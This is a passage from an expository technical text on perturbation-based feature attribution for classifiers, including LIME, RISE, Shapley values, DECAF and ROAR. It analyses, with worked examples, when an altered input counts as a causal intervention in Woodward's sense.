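LIME, as described earlier, greys out random sets of regions. A regression then finds the coefficients b that minimise

Σ_S π(S) (b₀ + Σ_{i in S} b_i − u(S))² + Ω(b).

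The weight π(S) gives more influence to altered images that resemble the original. The penalty Ω pushes small coefficients to zero, so that the explanation includes only a few regions. With equal weights and no penalty, the coefficients for the small image are the scores already given, 1/2 for each black pixel and 0 for the others.

RISE also uses random masks and fills the hidden regions with zeros, but it does not fit a regression. It scores each region by the classifier's average output over the masks that left that region visible. According to Covert and colleagues, the masks in the original experiments hid each region with probability 0.5. The number of masks varies widely. Lei You, for example, uses 256 per image in one experiment and 6,000 in another.

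When a black pixel of the small image is visible, the classifier needs only one of the other two black pixels, and the chance that at least one is visible is 3/4. When a white pixel is visible, the classifier still needs two of the three black pixels, and the chance is 1/2. RISE therefore gives the black pixels 3/4 and the white pixels 1/2, although the white pixels have no influence. A RISE score is informative only in comparison with other scores in the same map.

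Meaningful Perturbations does not score regions separately. It searches for one small area whose removal lowers the output as far as possible, and it removes the area by blurring it. In the notation above, the aim is to find the set S that minimises

u(D without S) + λ|S|,

where |S| is the number of pixels in S and λ is a price per pixel. Removing two black pixels from the small image lowers the output from 1 to 0 and costs 2λ. An analyst who sets λ below 1/2 will get two of the three black pixels, and the formula is indifferent as to which two. An analyst who sets it above 1/2 will get an empty set, which looks like a finding that nothing matters.

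A photograph has too many sets of pixels to try them all, so the software lets each pixel be partly blurred, with a mask value anywhere between 0 and 1, and uses gradients to improve the mask in small steps. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, write that learning such a mask takes hundreds of forward and backward passes through the network, and that the search generally needs extra constraints to avoid artefacts. It also needs the network's gradients, which are unavailable to someone who can only submit inputs.

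Unlike the other four, permutation importance scores features over a whole dataset. Suppose a second lender asks applicants only whether they have a job (x₁) and whether they own property (x₂). Of its applicants, 40% have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only a job and 10% have only property. The classifier accepts if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.4, so on any completed form it accepts only applicants with both. For simplicity, suppose that exactly these applicants would repay, so every decision is correct.

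In the procedure Du and colleagues describe, the analyst measures the classifier's accuracy on a test set, shuffles one feature's values among the rows while leaving the other columns unchanged, and measures the accuracy again. The drop in accuracy is that feature's importance. The analyst then restores the column and repeats the shuffling and measurement with the next one, which takes one pass through the test set per feature.

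Shuffling the ownership column gives each applicant an even chance of a "yes" in that column, whatever their real answer was. This doesn't change the decision for applicants without a job. Half of the applicants have a job, and the decision changes for half of them, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75% and ownership's score is 0.25.

### Nine ways to perturb one feature

Beth has a job and owns her flat, so her input to the second lender is (1, 1) and its output is 1. An analyst wants to know how much this output depends on x₂. Researchers call every procedure in the table below a "perturbation".

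| Sense of "perturbation" | What the analyst does with x₂ | Average output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimal change | Takes the slope of the output at x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Added noise | Adds a random amount, typically about 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed value: zero | Sets it to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed value: mean | Sets it to 0.5, the average over all applicants | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal resampling | Copies it from a random applicant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
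| Conditional resampling | Copies it from a random applicant with a job | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Deletion | Leaves it out | None | Undefined |
| Retraining | Trains a new classifier on x₁ alone | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Targeted edit | Changes "owner" to "not an owner" | 0 | 1 |

With x₂ set to zero, the sum is 1, which is below the threshold of 1.4, so Beth is rejected. With x₂ set to its mean, the sum is 1.5, so she is accepted. Half of all applicants own property, so marginal resampling leaves her accepted half the time. Among applicants with a job, the share who own property is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, so conditional resampling leaves her accepted 80% of the time. All four results are correct, but a reader can't interpret a report that "removing ownership lowered the output by 0.2" without knowing how the analyst removed it.

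The result for the mean is the strangest, because it sets x₂ to one half when every applicant either is or isn't an owner. Suppose the lender had used a threshold of 1.6 instead of 1.4. It would make the same decision on every possible form, but setting x₂ to its mean would now make it refuse Beth the loan. This perturbation tests the two classifiers on an input that no applicant could submit, which is the only kind of input on which they differ.

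Setting a feature to zero causes a different problem, because zero can be a real value. In this table, x₂ = 0 means that the applicant owns nothing, so setting x₂ to zero has the same effect as the targeted edit. In an image, zero may be black, which is also a colour that objects can have. Du and colleagues give the example of a green patch, which hides part of an image but which the classifier may treat as evidence for grass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists other common reference values, including a blurred image and a paraphrased sentence. Covert and colleagues describe one way to make zero mean "missing", which is to hide features at random during training, before any explanations are requested, so that the classifier learns to treat zeros as gaps.

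The two kinds of resampling differ because employment and property ownership are correlated in this population. Researchers disagree about which kind Shapley explanations should use. The choice also affects permutation importance. If the analyst shuffles ownership only among applicants who gave the same answer about employment, the second lender's accuracy falls to 84% instead of 75%.

The output is flat around (1, 1), so the gradient there is zero and small amounts of noise do not change Beth's result. This shows that she is not near the threshold, but it does not show that ownership is irrelevant, since a larger change to it would have led to her rejection.

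Retraining replaces the classifier as well as the input. The figure of 0.8 applies only if the new classifier returns the share of job-holders whom the old one accepted. If it returned a class instead, it would accept Beth and the drop would be 0. Covert and colleagues note that the outputs of such separately trained classifiers are not based on the original one. This can mislead people about which inputs the original used. If x₁ were an exact copy of x₂, retraining without x₂ would produce no drop, even for a classifier that had read only x₂. Retraining measures how well the remaining inputs can make up for the missing one, which a lender needs to know before it drops a question from its form.

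Covert and colleagues also require that once a feature has been removed, the output must not depend on the value it had. Two of the popular procedures do not fully remove features in this sense. Blurring leaves large shapes such as mountains visible. When LIME works on tables, it replaces a yes-or-no value with the opposite one. Beth's property ownership becomes a no, but for an applicant with a job and no property it becomes a yes. The second lender now rejects Beth and accepts the other applicant, so anyone who sees the two outputs can work out the original answers.

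### Deleting a word

The table has no result for deletion because a classifier with two inputs can't run on one. Du and colleagues distinguish omission, which removes the feature, from occlusion, which replaces it with a reference value. They call omission impractical because few models allow a feature to be unknown. Text seems to be an exception, since a sentence with a word missing is still a sequence of tokens that a language model can process.

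The review "I was unhappy with the service" has seven tokens if "un" and "happy" are separate. Deleting "un" puts "happy" next to "was" and moves "happy", "with", "the" and "service" one place earlier. Language models usually process a token together with its position, so the deletion also changes the network's input for those four tokens.

Suppose a classifier labels every review of six tokens or fewer "positive" and all longer reviews "negative". It uses only the token count, so replacing any token with another leaves the result unchanged. But deleting any one token from a seven-token review changes the result to "positive", which makes all seven tokens appear to matter.

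To keep the input's length and its tokens' positions fixed, an analyst can replace a token with a random token or with a padding token, which normally fills up short inputs. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, point out that such tests favour words whose meaning is far from that of the replacement token. They also warn that a sentence with tokens removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone.

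Their paper is about language models that predict the next token, which are in effect classifiers with one class for every token in the vocabulary. They say that changing the number or position of tokens affects the explanation directly, apart from any effect it has through the prediction. For example, an explanation of the original review has seven scores and an explanation of the shortened one has six, so an analyst has to decide which scores belong together before comparing them.

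Amara and colleagues encourage researchers to change one token at a time. In one of their examples, they replace "loving" with "strict" in "My grandmother is a loving individual, however she also tends to be" and look at how the model's next word changes. If both words are single tokens, the other tokens keep their positions. This is a targeted edit, because the analyst chooses the new word for its meaning. The result shows only the effect of replacing "loving" with "strict", and a different substitute could give a different answer. Amara and colleagues suggest choosing substitutes by their distance from the original word in a model's internal representation, but they acknowledge that the cut-off between a small and a large change of meaning is subjective.

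### Removing, adding and averaging

Analysts who agree on the filler can still disagree about the summary. Alice's lender accepts an employed applicant who is male or owns property. One applicant is an employed man who owns his flat. If the entries for his job and address stay fixed and the filler for gender and property is 0, the classifier computes "a OR b", where a is being male and b is owning property. Both are 1 for this applicant.

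Removing either feature leaves the other in place, so the output stays at 1 and both features score 0. Adding either feature to an input in which both are 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, so both score 1. Shapley methods add the features one after another, in every possible order, and average the changes for each feature. The feature added first gets the whole increase and the other gets nothing, so each scores 1/2 on average over the two orders.

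The next table sets these results beside those for "a AND b", which is how the second lender treats Beth.

| Summary | a OR b | a AND b |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature (occlusion) | 0 each | 1 each |
| Add one feature to the baseline | 1 each | 0 each |
| Average over orders (Shapley) | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Average when visible (RISE) | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Smallest set whose removal gives 0 | Both features | Either feature |
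| Smallest set that is enough for 1 | Either feature | Both features |

Removing one feature at a time cannot distinguish a feature that has a substitute from one the classifier ignores. An auditor who changed the gender entry of every employed man with property would see no decisions change, although gender alone is enough to get these men accepted. Adding one feature at a time fails in the opposite situation, because it gives 0 to a feature that is required but not enough on its own.

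The Shapley average avoids both errors, and its scores add up to the total change in the output. But it gives the same scores for OR and AND, so a reader who sees 1/2 for each feature can't tell whether the applicant would still get the loan without one of them. The two searches for a smallest set distinguish OR from AND, but they give no scores, and when either feature would do, the software usually reports only one. Meaningful Perturbations searches for a set to remove, with the penalty λ added. Other methods in the framework search for a set that is enough by itself.

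LIME can produce any of the first three rows, depending on its weights π. With equal weights and no penalty, its coefficients for "a OR b" are 1/2 each. If π gives weight only to the complete input and to inputs with one feature missing, the coefficients are 0 each. Covert and colleagues show that this weighting reproduces the remove-one summary in general. If π gives weight only to the empty input and to inputs with a single feature, the coefficients are 1 each. A statement that "LIME found no effect of gender" is therefore incomplete without the weights.

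### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

Lei You objects that the size of a response doesn't show what it means, and proposes a method called DECAF that divides it into three parts. It starts from two complete inputs, an original x⁺ and a version x⁻ in which one factor is different. Both begin as the same uninformative image, and the analyst reveals them step by step until each is complete. At stage t, which runs from 0 to 1, the response is

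r(t) = q(x⁺(t)) − q(x⁻(t)),

where q is the classifier's score. The final difference is d = r(1). The analyst also chooses a small threshold ε and sorts the responses as follows:

- If d is at least ε in size, responses with the same sign as d count as evidence (E), and responses with the opposite sign count as contradiction (C).
- If d is smaller than ε, every response counts as fragility (F).

The averages of E, C and F over the stages add up to the average size of the response. For example, if the responses at three equally weighted stages are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, the average size is 0.2, of which about 0.17 is evidence and 0.03 is contradiction. Responses of 0.4, −0.2 and 0 also have an average size of 0.2, but all of it is fragility.

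The OR example shows that even a stable classifier can show "fragility". Let x⁺ be (1, 1) and x⁻ be (0, 1), so that only gender differs. Both are accepted, so d is 0. If the analyst starts from (0, 0) and reveals gender first, the two inputs pass through (1, 0) and (0, 0), with outputs 1 and 0. This response of 1 counts as fragility. If the analyst reveals ownership first, both inputs pass through (0, 1) and there is no response. Ownership can substitute for gender in this classifier, and whether that counts as fragility depends on the order in which the features are revealed. Lei You does say that fragility alone does not identify a cause, and that it may come from unrealistic inputs or from uncertainty near a class boundary.

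In controlled experiments, the components corresponded to distinct behaviours. One experiment used computer-generated scenes of simple objects, in which a researcher can change the colour of the object or the wall without changing anything else. Lei You trained 30 networks on tasks in which changing the wall colour preserved, removed or reversed the effect of the object's colour. Across these networks, contradiction had a correlation of 0.961 with how often the labels swapped, compared with −0.036 for total response.

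The test on natural photographs uses ImageNet-9, a dataset with nine broad classes in which the same object appears on different backgrounds. One pair of images might show the same dog on two backgrounds, one from another dog photograph and one from a random class. In a second kind of pair, the second background comes from the next class in a fixed list. Both images in a pair fade in from the same blur over nine stages. Here q is the probability of the true class, and ε is 0.02.

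The audit covers 72 networks. Of these, 24 are existing image classifiers, and Lei You trained the other 48 on four versions of the data, including one with misleading backgrounds and one with no backgrounds, so that they would rely on backgrounds to different degrees. The paper checks the three components against three behaviours that it measures separately:

- For evidence, the network is right with the same-class background, but a random-class background changes its answer or lowers the probability of the true class by at least 0.20.
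- For contradiction, the new background makes the network switch from the object's class to the background's class.
- For fragility, the change of background shifts the probability by less than 0.02, but blur, noise or another corruption of the background changes the answer or shifts the probability by at least 0.20.

The most prominent result comes from a part of the study with 32 networks and 768 objects. It included 8,289 comparisons between cases whose total responses differed by at most 5%. The largest of the three components matched a behaviour that was present in 96.4% of these comparisons, while total response alone did so in 35.0%.

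The gap between those figures overstates what DECAF adds. A single number cannot show which of three labels applies, so 35% is about what guessing would achieve. The definitions also overlap, because the 0.02 cut-off for counting a response as fragility is part of the definition of the corresponding behaviour. A more demanding test measured how well the scores ranked cases within narrow bands of total response, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DECAF scored 0.677, compared with 0.517 for total response.

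On the same scale, evidence scored 0.930 for identifying reliance on the background, but the plain final difference scored higher, at 0.960. Fragility scored 0.878 for identifying hidden sensitivity, compared with 0.433 for total response. That gap is puzzling, because fragility and total response are equal by definition for any pair with a final difference below 0.02, so they would have to rank the same pairs identically. The two scores must come from different cases or different responses.

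Lei You's results on the order of revealing are more useful for judging perturbation methods in general. With the same networks and final images, total response was nearly 80% higher when the images appeared patch by patch than when they faded in. Evidence hardly changed, but contradiction rose about 1.8-fold and fragility more than fourfold. Rankings of the networks by total response correlated only weakly between the two procedures (0.17 and 0.26 for the two kinds of background), while rankings by evidence correlated strongly (0.86 and 0.77).

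The choice of filler had a similar effect in experiments on FunnyBirds, a dataset of bird images with separable parts. Lei You ranked the parts by how much removing each one changed the classifier's output, then compared this ranking with the effects of removal measured in a test. The average correlation was 0.913 when the test removed parts in the same way, and 0.324 when it filled the gaps with other material.

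## When an altered input counts as a causal intervention

Researchers sometimes describe perturbations, such as painting over part of an image, deleting a word or retraining a network on fewer inputs, as interventions. Philosophers of causation use that word more strictly. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, describes an intervention as an idealised experiment that changes one variable from outside in such a way that any change in a second variable occurs only because of the change in the first.

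One of his examples is a barometer in a region where changes in atmospheric pressure are the only cause of both storms and the barometer's reading, and the reading has no effect on storms. Someone who lowered the reading by lowering the atmospheric pressure would get a storm and might wrongly conclude that the reading caused it. In a better experiment, they would use a random number generator to choose a high or low reading and drive a nail through the dial to hold it there. The reading would then make no difference to whether a storm occurred.

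### Woodward's four conditions

Let I be the action, X the variable it changes and Y the variable that may respond. Let G be the generalisation under test, which describes how Y depends on X. Woodward requires that:

- M1: I changes the value of X for a particular individual, and the change is entirely due to I.
- M2: According to G, this change in X changes Y.
- M3: I affects Y only through X, if at all. It does not alter other causes of Y or the way Y depends on them.
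- M4: I is not correlated with other causes of Y.

M3 and M4 do not apply to causes of Y that lie on the path from I through X to Y. If a drug works by killing a bacterium, a trial of the drug can meet the conditions even though the drug changes the number of bacteria. The trial violates M3 if patients recover because knowing that they are being treated makes them hopeful, and it violates M4 if the treated patients were healthier to begin with.

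The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a later version of the conditions, which omits G and requires that I be the only cause of X. Neither version mentions people, so a natural process can meet the conditions. A deliberate human action can also fail to meet them. For example, an experimenter who watches the pressure and sets the barometer's dial to match has manipulated the barometer without intervening on it in Woodward's sense, because the settings are correlated with the pressure, which is a cause of storms.

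### Checking an edit to Alice's form

Suppose an analyst changes the "owner" entry from 0 to 1 on a copy of Alice's loan application and reruns the lender's classifier f. X is that entry and Y is the output of f.

M1 requires an individual that has one value before the change and another after it. The form qualifies, because it is still the same form when the entry in its ownership box changes. Alice does not qualify, because she still rents her flat, and neither does the list of her four values, because changing one value produces a different list.

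M2 holds for ownership because the rule in f predicts that flipping it will change Alice's result. If G is that same rule, M2 does not hold for address, because the rule predicts no change. But if an auditor suspects that address matters to this lender, flipping the address is a proper test of that hypothesis. The hypothesis fails the test because Alice's result does not change.

M3 holds because the four entries are all that f receives about Alice, and the analyst has changed only one of them. Deleting a token from a customer review can violate M3 because it also moves the later tokens.

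M4 holds automatically when the analyst compares two runs on one form, since the other entries are the same in both. It can fail when the analyst alters many forms and averages the results. Marginal resampling, which copies the ownership entry from a random applicant, satisfies M4. Conditional resampling violates it by copying the entry from an applicant with the same employment status, so the new entries are correlated with employment, which also affects the decision. Each edit is still an intervention on one form, but the edits together do not isolate the effect of ownership.

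Woodward notes that a researcher running a drug trial has to compare groups of patients. An analyst who controls f can run f on the same form with either entry, so claims about f's output are among the easiest causal claims to test.

The same control gives no information about the world outside f. Suppose a classifier forecasts storms from the barometer reading alone. Typing in a lower reading changes its forecast, and so does fixing the barometer's needle at a lower reading if the instrument feeds the classifier, but neither changes the weather. In Woodward's account, an intervention on X is always an intervention with respect to some Y. When Y is the forecast, changing the reading has an effect, but when Y is the storm, it has none. The low reading therefore explains why the classifier forecast a storm, but not why a storm occurred.

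It also matters which way the analyst reads the equation. If an employed woman got a loan, one can deduce from f's rule that she owns property. Setting the output to "accept" in this calculation gives "owner" the value 1, but marking Alice's application as accepted would not make her a property owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* make the general point that one can calculate a variable under different settings of another without the second being a cause of the first. For f the causal direction is clear, because the program reads the entries and then produces the output.

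### What has to stay the same

Woodward holds that a generalisation is explanatory if it continues to hold when someone changes the variables it mentions, which he calls invariance under interventions. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume, meets this condition. Someone who heats a gas in a rigid container can use the law to work out the new pressure, and also what the pressure would have been at another temperature. The statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes fails the condition, because putting a penny into his pocket would not have turned the penny into a dime. Both generalisations would still hold if the position of Mars changed, but neither mentions that variable.

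Invariance comes in degrees. To count as explanatory, a generalisation must hold under some interventions, but not necessarily all. The range of changes over which it holds is its domain of invariance.

The full rule holds for every form because it is what f computes. Explanations usually give a shorter rule, such as "the lender accepts owners and rejects everyone else". This holds for employed women at any address. It fails if the analyst changes "male" to 1, since f accepts employed men with or without property, and it also fails if the applicant has no job. So it is a good explanation for Alice as long as she is also told its domain. If every applicant from the centre happened to be unemployed this year, "the lender rejects people from the centre" would be true of this year's applicants in the same way as the statement about Clinton's coins, but changing the address on their forms would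 not get any of them a loan.

Liu and Lorini argue that the explanations in use for classifiers all rest on invariance under intervention, an idea they take from Woodward and Hitchcock's *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I* (2003). In Woodward and Hitchcock's account a generalisation stays the same, while in work on classifiers the decision usually does, a difference that Liu and Lorini acknowledge but treat as minor. For example, "not male and not an owner" explains Alice's rejection, in one of Liu and Lorini's senses, because no change to her job or address would alter the decision as long as those two values stay fixed.

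A feature can pass Liu and Lorini's test for a sufficient explanation and still fail Woodward's test. Woodward discusses a Mr Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. Woodward argues that the pills don't explain this, because Jones still would not get pregnant if he stopped taking them. Now suppose a classifier returns "can become pregnant" only for women who are not on the pill. As long as the entry "takes the pill" stays fixed, its output for Jones is "no" whatever sex is entered, so the entry passes Liu and Lorini's test.

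Being male also fails Woodward's test here, because changing only that entry gives a woman on the pill, and the decision stays the same. Either value alone is enough for the decision, and Woodward explicitly sets aside such cases of overdetermination. Liu and Lorini also define a contrastive explanation, which names values whose change would alter the decision. This second notion is the one that resembles Woodward's. "Invariant under intervention" can refer to interventions on the features an explanation names or on all the others, so a reader should check which is meant.

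Liu and Lorini use "perturbation", "intervention" and "manipulation" as synonyms for switching feature values. This is harmless where every switch is a separate edit to one entry. Woodward also uses "manipulation" for an intervention, but the example of the experimenter who matches the dial to the pressure shows that the ordinary word covers more. "Manipulation" also has an unrelated meaning, tampering with an explanation so that it misleads. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the word in this sense when it lists "adversarial manipulation" among the failures of attribution methods.

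### Body-mass index and other dependent features

Woodward doubts that anyone can intervene on a variable whose values are "trout", "kitten" and "raven", because we have no coherent idea of changing a raven into a kitten. But an analyst can easily intervene on a model's input by replacing "raven" with "kitten" in a database, or by pasting a kitten's pixels over a raven's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of intervention. A setting intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant, whether or not anything could bring that about. A possibility-constrained intervention must also be possible in some sense, at least in that someone can describe it coherently and work out its results.

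Body-mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Suppose a clinic's classifier reads height, weight and the index as three separate inputs and computes the score

s = 4 × index − weight.

For a patient who is 1.70 m tall, height squared is 2.89, so gaining 2.89 kg raises the body mass index by exactly 1.

| Change | Weight | Index | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.25 | 25 | 27.75 |
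| Index entry raised by 1 | 72.25 | 26 | 31.75 |
| Weight entry raised by 2.89 | 75.14 | 25 | 24.86 |
| Patient gains 2.89 kg | 75.14 | 26 | 28.86 |

No patient could have the values in the second and third rows, because no one can change their index while keeping their height and weight. The classifier still returns a score for these rows, and as edits to single inputs they meet all of Woodward's conditions. They correctly show that f adds points for the index and subtracts them for weight. But if a patient who was told "weight lowers your score" gained 2.89 kg, their score would go up.

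The encyclopedia's distinction between direct and total causes applies here. X is a direct cause of Y if changing X while holding all other variables fixed changes Y. It is a total cause if changing X changes Y when the other variables are free to respond. X can be one without being the other. If the classifier multiplied the index by 2.89 instead of 4, the patient's gain would not change the score, although changing either entry alone still would.

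A patient's body mass index is defined by height and weight, so it cannot change unless at least one of them does. The clinic's software may compute the index from the recorded height and weight, but a programmer can overwrite the result without changing either entry. Changing the index alone can therefore make sense when the system being studied is the software, but not when it is the patient.

Employment and property ownership are a milder case. They are correlated, but some people without a job own a flat, so changing one entry while keeping the other produces an unusual applicant rather than an impossible one.

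### Patches that do more than remove

A grey square over a dog's head hides its ears and may also hide a red collar. The square is a clean intervention if X is the set of pixels under it, but it breaks M3 if X is "the dog has ears", because it also changes the output by hiding the collar. If the dogs in the training photographs often wore collars and the wolves never did, the classifier may depend on the collar and ignore the ears. To test the effect of the ears, an analyst has to change them and leave the collar visible, which is simple in a computer-generated scene but much harder in a photograph.

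The replacement can also introduce new evidence. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "cat" score of 0.9. Painting the cat's face grey lowers the score to 0.6, and replacing it with a dog's face lowers the score to 0.1. The encyclopedia defines a causal effect as the difference between the outcomes at two settings of X in given circumstances. The drops of 0.3 and 0.8 are therefore both correct effects of the same region, the first for a cat's face compared with grey and the second for a cat's face compared with a dog's.

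However, the second result should not be reported as the effect of removing the cat's face, because the dog's face itself influences the output, like the placebo in the drug trial. If the score falls by at least 0.3 with each of several fillers, the loss of the cat's face is a more plausible reason than any particular filler.

The philosopher Cartwright writes that, in science generally, different kinds of intervention lead to different kinds of test, and different causal claims let us do different things. For example, a result about the pixels under the square is enough to predict what f will do when the square is there, but someone who wants to retrain f so that it no longer relies on collars needs the narrower result about the collar itself.

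### Inputs unlike those in ordinary use

An unrealistic input has a real effect on f's output, but that effect may be a poor guide to how f treats the inputs it normally receives. For example, entering "half an owner" distinguished the second lender's threshold of 1.4 from one of 1.6, but that difference could never affect a real applicant.

This problem is more serious for neural networks because training fits them to particular data. If none of the training photographs had a grey square in it, training did not settle how the network should respond to one. Sarpong and Commey explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a drop in the score may then reflect how strange the altered image is, rather than the importance of what the analyst removed. One simple control is to put the same square over a part of the picture that should not matter, such as empty sky. If the score falls about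 as much there, the square itself is probably responsible.

Whether strange inputs are a defect depends on what the test is for. Someone checking a classifier for a hidden rule, or for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, has good reason to try inputs that no honest user would submit. There is much less reason to use them when explaining why a hospital's classifier flagged a patient.

One remedy is to make the altered image look realistic. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2020), Agarwal and Nguyen modified three existing methods (sliding-patch occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbations) so that a generative network filled each removed region with plausible content instead of grey or blur. They reported that the altered images were more realistic and the explanations depended less on the methods' settings.

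Realistic filling can make an explanation understate a feature the classifier depends on. The generator fills the hidden region based on what remains visible, so it behaves like conditional resampling. If an analyst hides one wheel of a car, a good generator may well fill the gap with another wheel. The score then stays high even if the classifier depends on wheels, and the explanation assigns the wheel little or no importance.

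The other remedy is to train the network on altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It tests attribution methods as follows:

1. Use the method to score the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of the pixels in each image.
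3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If accuracy falls sharply, the method has found pixels that carry information about the class. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each share of pixels, because networks trained on the same data can differ by chance.

The test requires training many networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, a 2019 paper, repeated it for eight attribution methods, removing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and training three networks for each method and percentage. Training all 120 networks on the large ImageNet collection would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used a small network and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Integrated Gradients did poorly, although it satisfies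 several of the formal axioms that people use to recommend attribution methods. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from the network's later layers, was among the best.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar ranking of methods, also on CIFAR-10. Removing pixels from most to least important, as ranked by Integrated Gradients and two other methods, did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Removing the pixels that Grad-CAM and three others ranked highest did reduce accuracy.

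Integrated Gradients may still describe the network correctly, because, as Hooker and colleagues note, the same information may be present in another feature. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation on CIFAR-10, since other methods found pixels whose removal did lower accuracy. Even so, the original network may have relied on pixels for which the new network found a substitute.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the importance scores. If the claim is about the original network, retraining violates Woodward's condition M3, because it changes how the output depends on all the remaining pixels. The same procedure is still a valid intervention on the training data with respect to the accuracy of the resulting network.

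Even the new network's accuracy can mislead. The attribution method chooses different pixels in each image, so the holes can carry information. If a method removes exactly the pixels of each aeroplane, it leaves an aeroplane-shaped hole, which a new network can learn to recognise. The network could then stay accurate, and an excellent method would score badly. The 2021 results give some reason to think that the shape of the removed area matters, since smoothing one method's map improved its score to the level of the best two.

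Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of an attribution method because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. But it does so only by replacing the original network with one retrained on altered inputs. For a claim about a particular classifier already in use, running that classifier with several fillers for the removed features is better evidence, even though the inputs are unfamiliar to it.

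### The network as a causal model

So far f has been a single equation. Someone with access to a neural network's interior can also treat the network as a causal model with one equation for each neuron. Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) did this in *Neural Network Attributions*, then substituted the equations into one another until only the inputs and the output remained. They defined the effect of an input value as the average output with the input set to that value, minus a baseline.

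This average can differ from an observed one. The second lender accepts 80% of its property owners, but its average under do(owner = 1) is 50%, the share of all applicants who have a job.

Substituting one causal equation into another loses information about interventions on the variable it eliminates, as a pair of equations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Let Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V stand for outside influences. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The new equation gives the same Z as the original pair for every X, U and V, but it no longer contains Y, so it can't predict what would happen to Z if someone set Y directly. If X is an input, Y a neuron and Z the output, the shortened model predicts the effects of editing the input but not those of editing the neuron.

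### Interventional, associational or correlational

Researchers who agree on this arithmetic still label attribution scores in conflicting ways. Shapley values that use the marginal expectation fill missing entries from the whole population. Janzing and colleagues call these values interventional because filling an entry this way amounts to setting it. Sarpong and Commey hold that most attribution methods compute associational quantities. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) calls SHAP scores correlational.

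The second label seems inconsistent with the rest of the survey. Sarpong and Commey define a causal effect of a feature as the change in the prediction under an outside intervention on that feature, and they describe the marginal value function as a "hard intervention". By their own definition, Shapley values of this kind should be causal. The conflict goes away if "feature" means an entry in the model's input in one passage and a real-world attribute in the other. Predicting what f would return for a person whose attributes had changed requires assumptions about where the data came from, because one attribute may affect another, whereas setting input entries requires none. The associational label is right for questions about real-world attributes but too broad for questions about input entries.

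Xie and Al-Moubayed study GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using sentences from film reviews. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations of one layer into 32,768 features. They train two small classifiers, called probes, to tell positive reviews from negative ones from these features. One probe is linear and is correct 76% of the time, while the other is a small neural network that uses only 116 of the features and is correct 73.5% of the time. SHAP is used to explain a probe's output.

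To test the scores, they intervened on the language model instead, setting a feature to zero or adding a fixed amount to it. They then converted the features back into activations and let GPT-2 continue from there. They measured GPT-2's raw score for "wonderful" minus its raw score for "awful" as the next word. Because converting activations to features and back introduces errors, they compared each result with a run that made the same conversion without the edit.

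GPT-2 does not use the probes, so SHAP and the interventions concern different systems. For the linear probe, the SHAP score of feature j is

w_j (x_j − μ_j),

where w_j is the probe's weight, x_j the feature's value and μ_j its average in a reference sample. This is exactly how much the probe's output would fall if someone set feature j to that average. The score is interventional for the probe. It is only correlational for GPT-2, because the probe's weights reflect which features go with positive reviews, and a feature can do so without having any influence on the next word. It would be like a barometer inside the network.

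| Label | System | What someone sets | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, for Janzing and colleagues | The classifier | Its input entries | Its score |
| Associational, for Sarpong and Commey | The classifier and the people it judges | Real-world attributes | The classifier's score |
| Correlational, for Xie and Al-Moubayed | GPT-2 Small | Features in one layer | "Wonderful" minus "awful" |

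Across the 116 features, the size of a SHAP score correlated weakly with the size of the measured effect on GPT-2's behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one, and both are unlikely to be due to chance. For the direction of the effect (whether a feature pushes GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful"), the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. The linear probe's plain weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

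Xie and Al-Moubayed say that four of eight tests for the linear probe survived a correction for multiple comparisons, and later that two of four did. The two counts are compatible. SHAP and two gradient methods give identical scores for a linear probe, so the count of four includes the same successful test three times.

For the neural probe, the three methods can disagree, with correlations between their scores ranging from 0.42 to 0.80. They still agreed considerably better with one another than with GPT-2, as one would expect of methods that all explain the same probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed are right to warn against taking such agreement as evidence of a causal effect on the language model. But the weak correlations with GPT-2 don't show that SHAP describes the probe badly. Testing that would require editing the features and reading the probe's output.

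Xie and Al-Moubayed also tried sentences in which they knew what had changed, either adding a clause that expressed a sentiment or deleting the only word that did. GPT-2's preference between the two words moved in the expected direction in 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions. SHAP scores for the edited sentence correlated at 0.54 with the measured effects of its features after an addition, but at only 0.25 after a deletion. They suspect that deleting a word spreads the change over many features, each of which moves too little for the method to detect.

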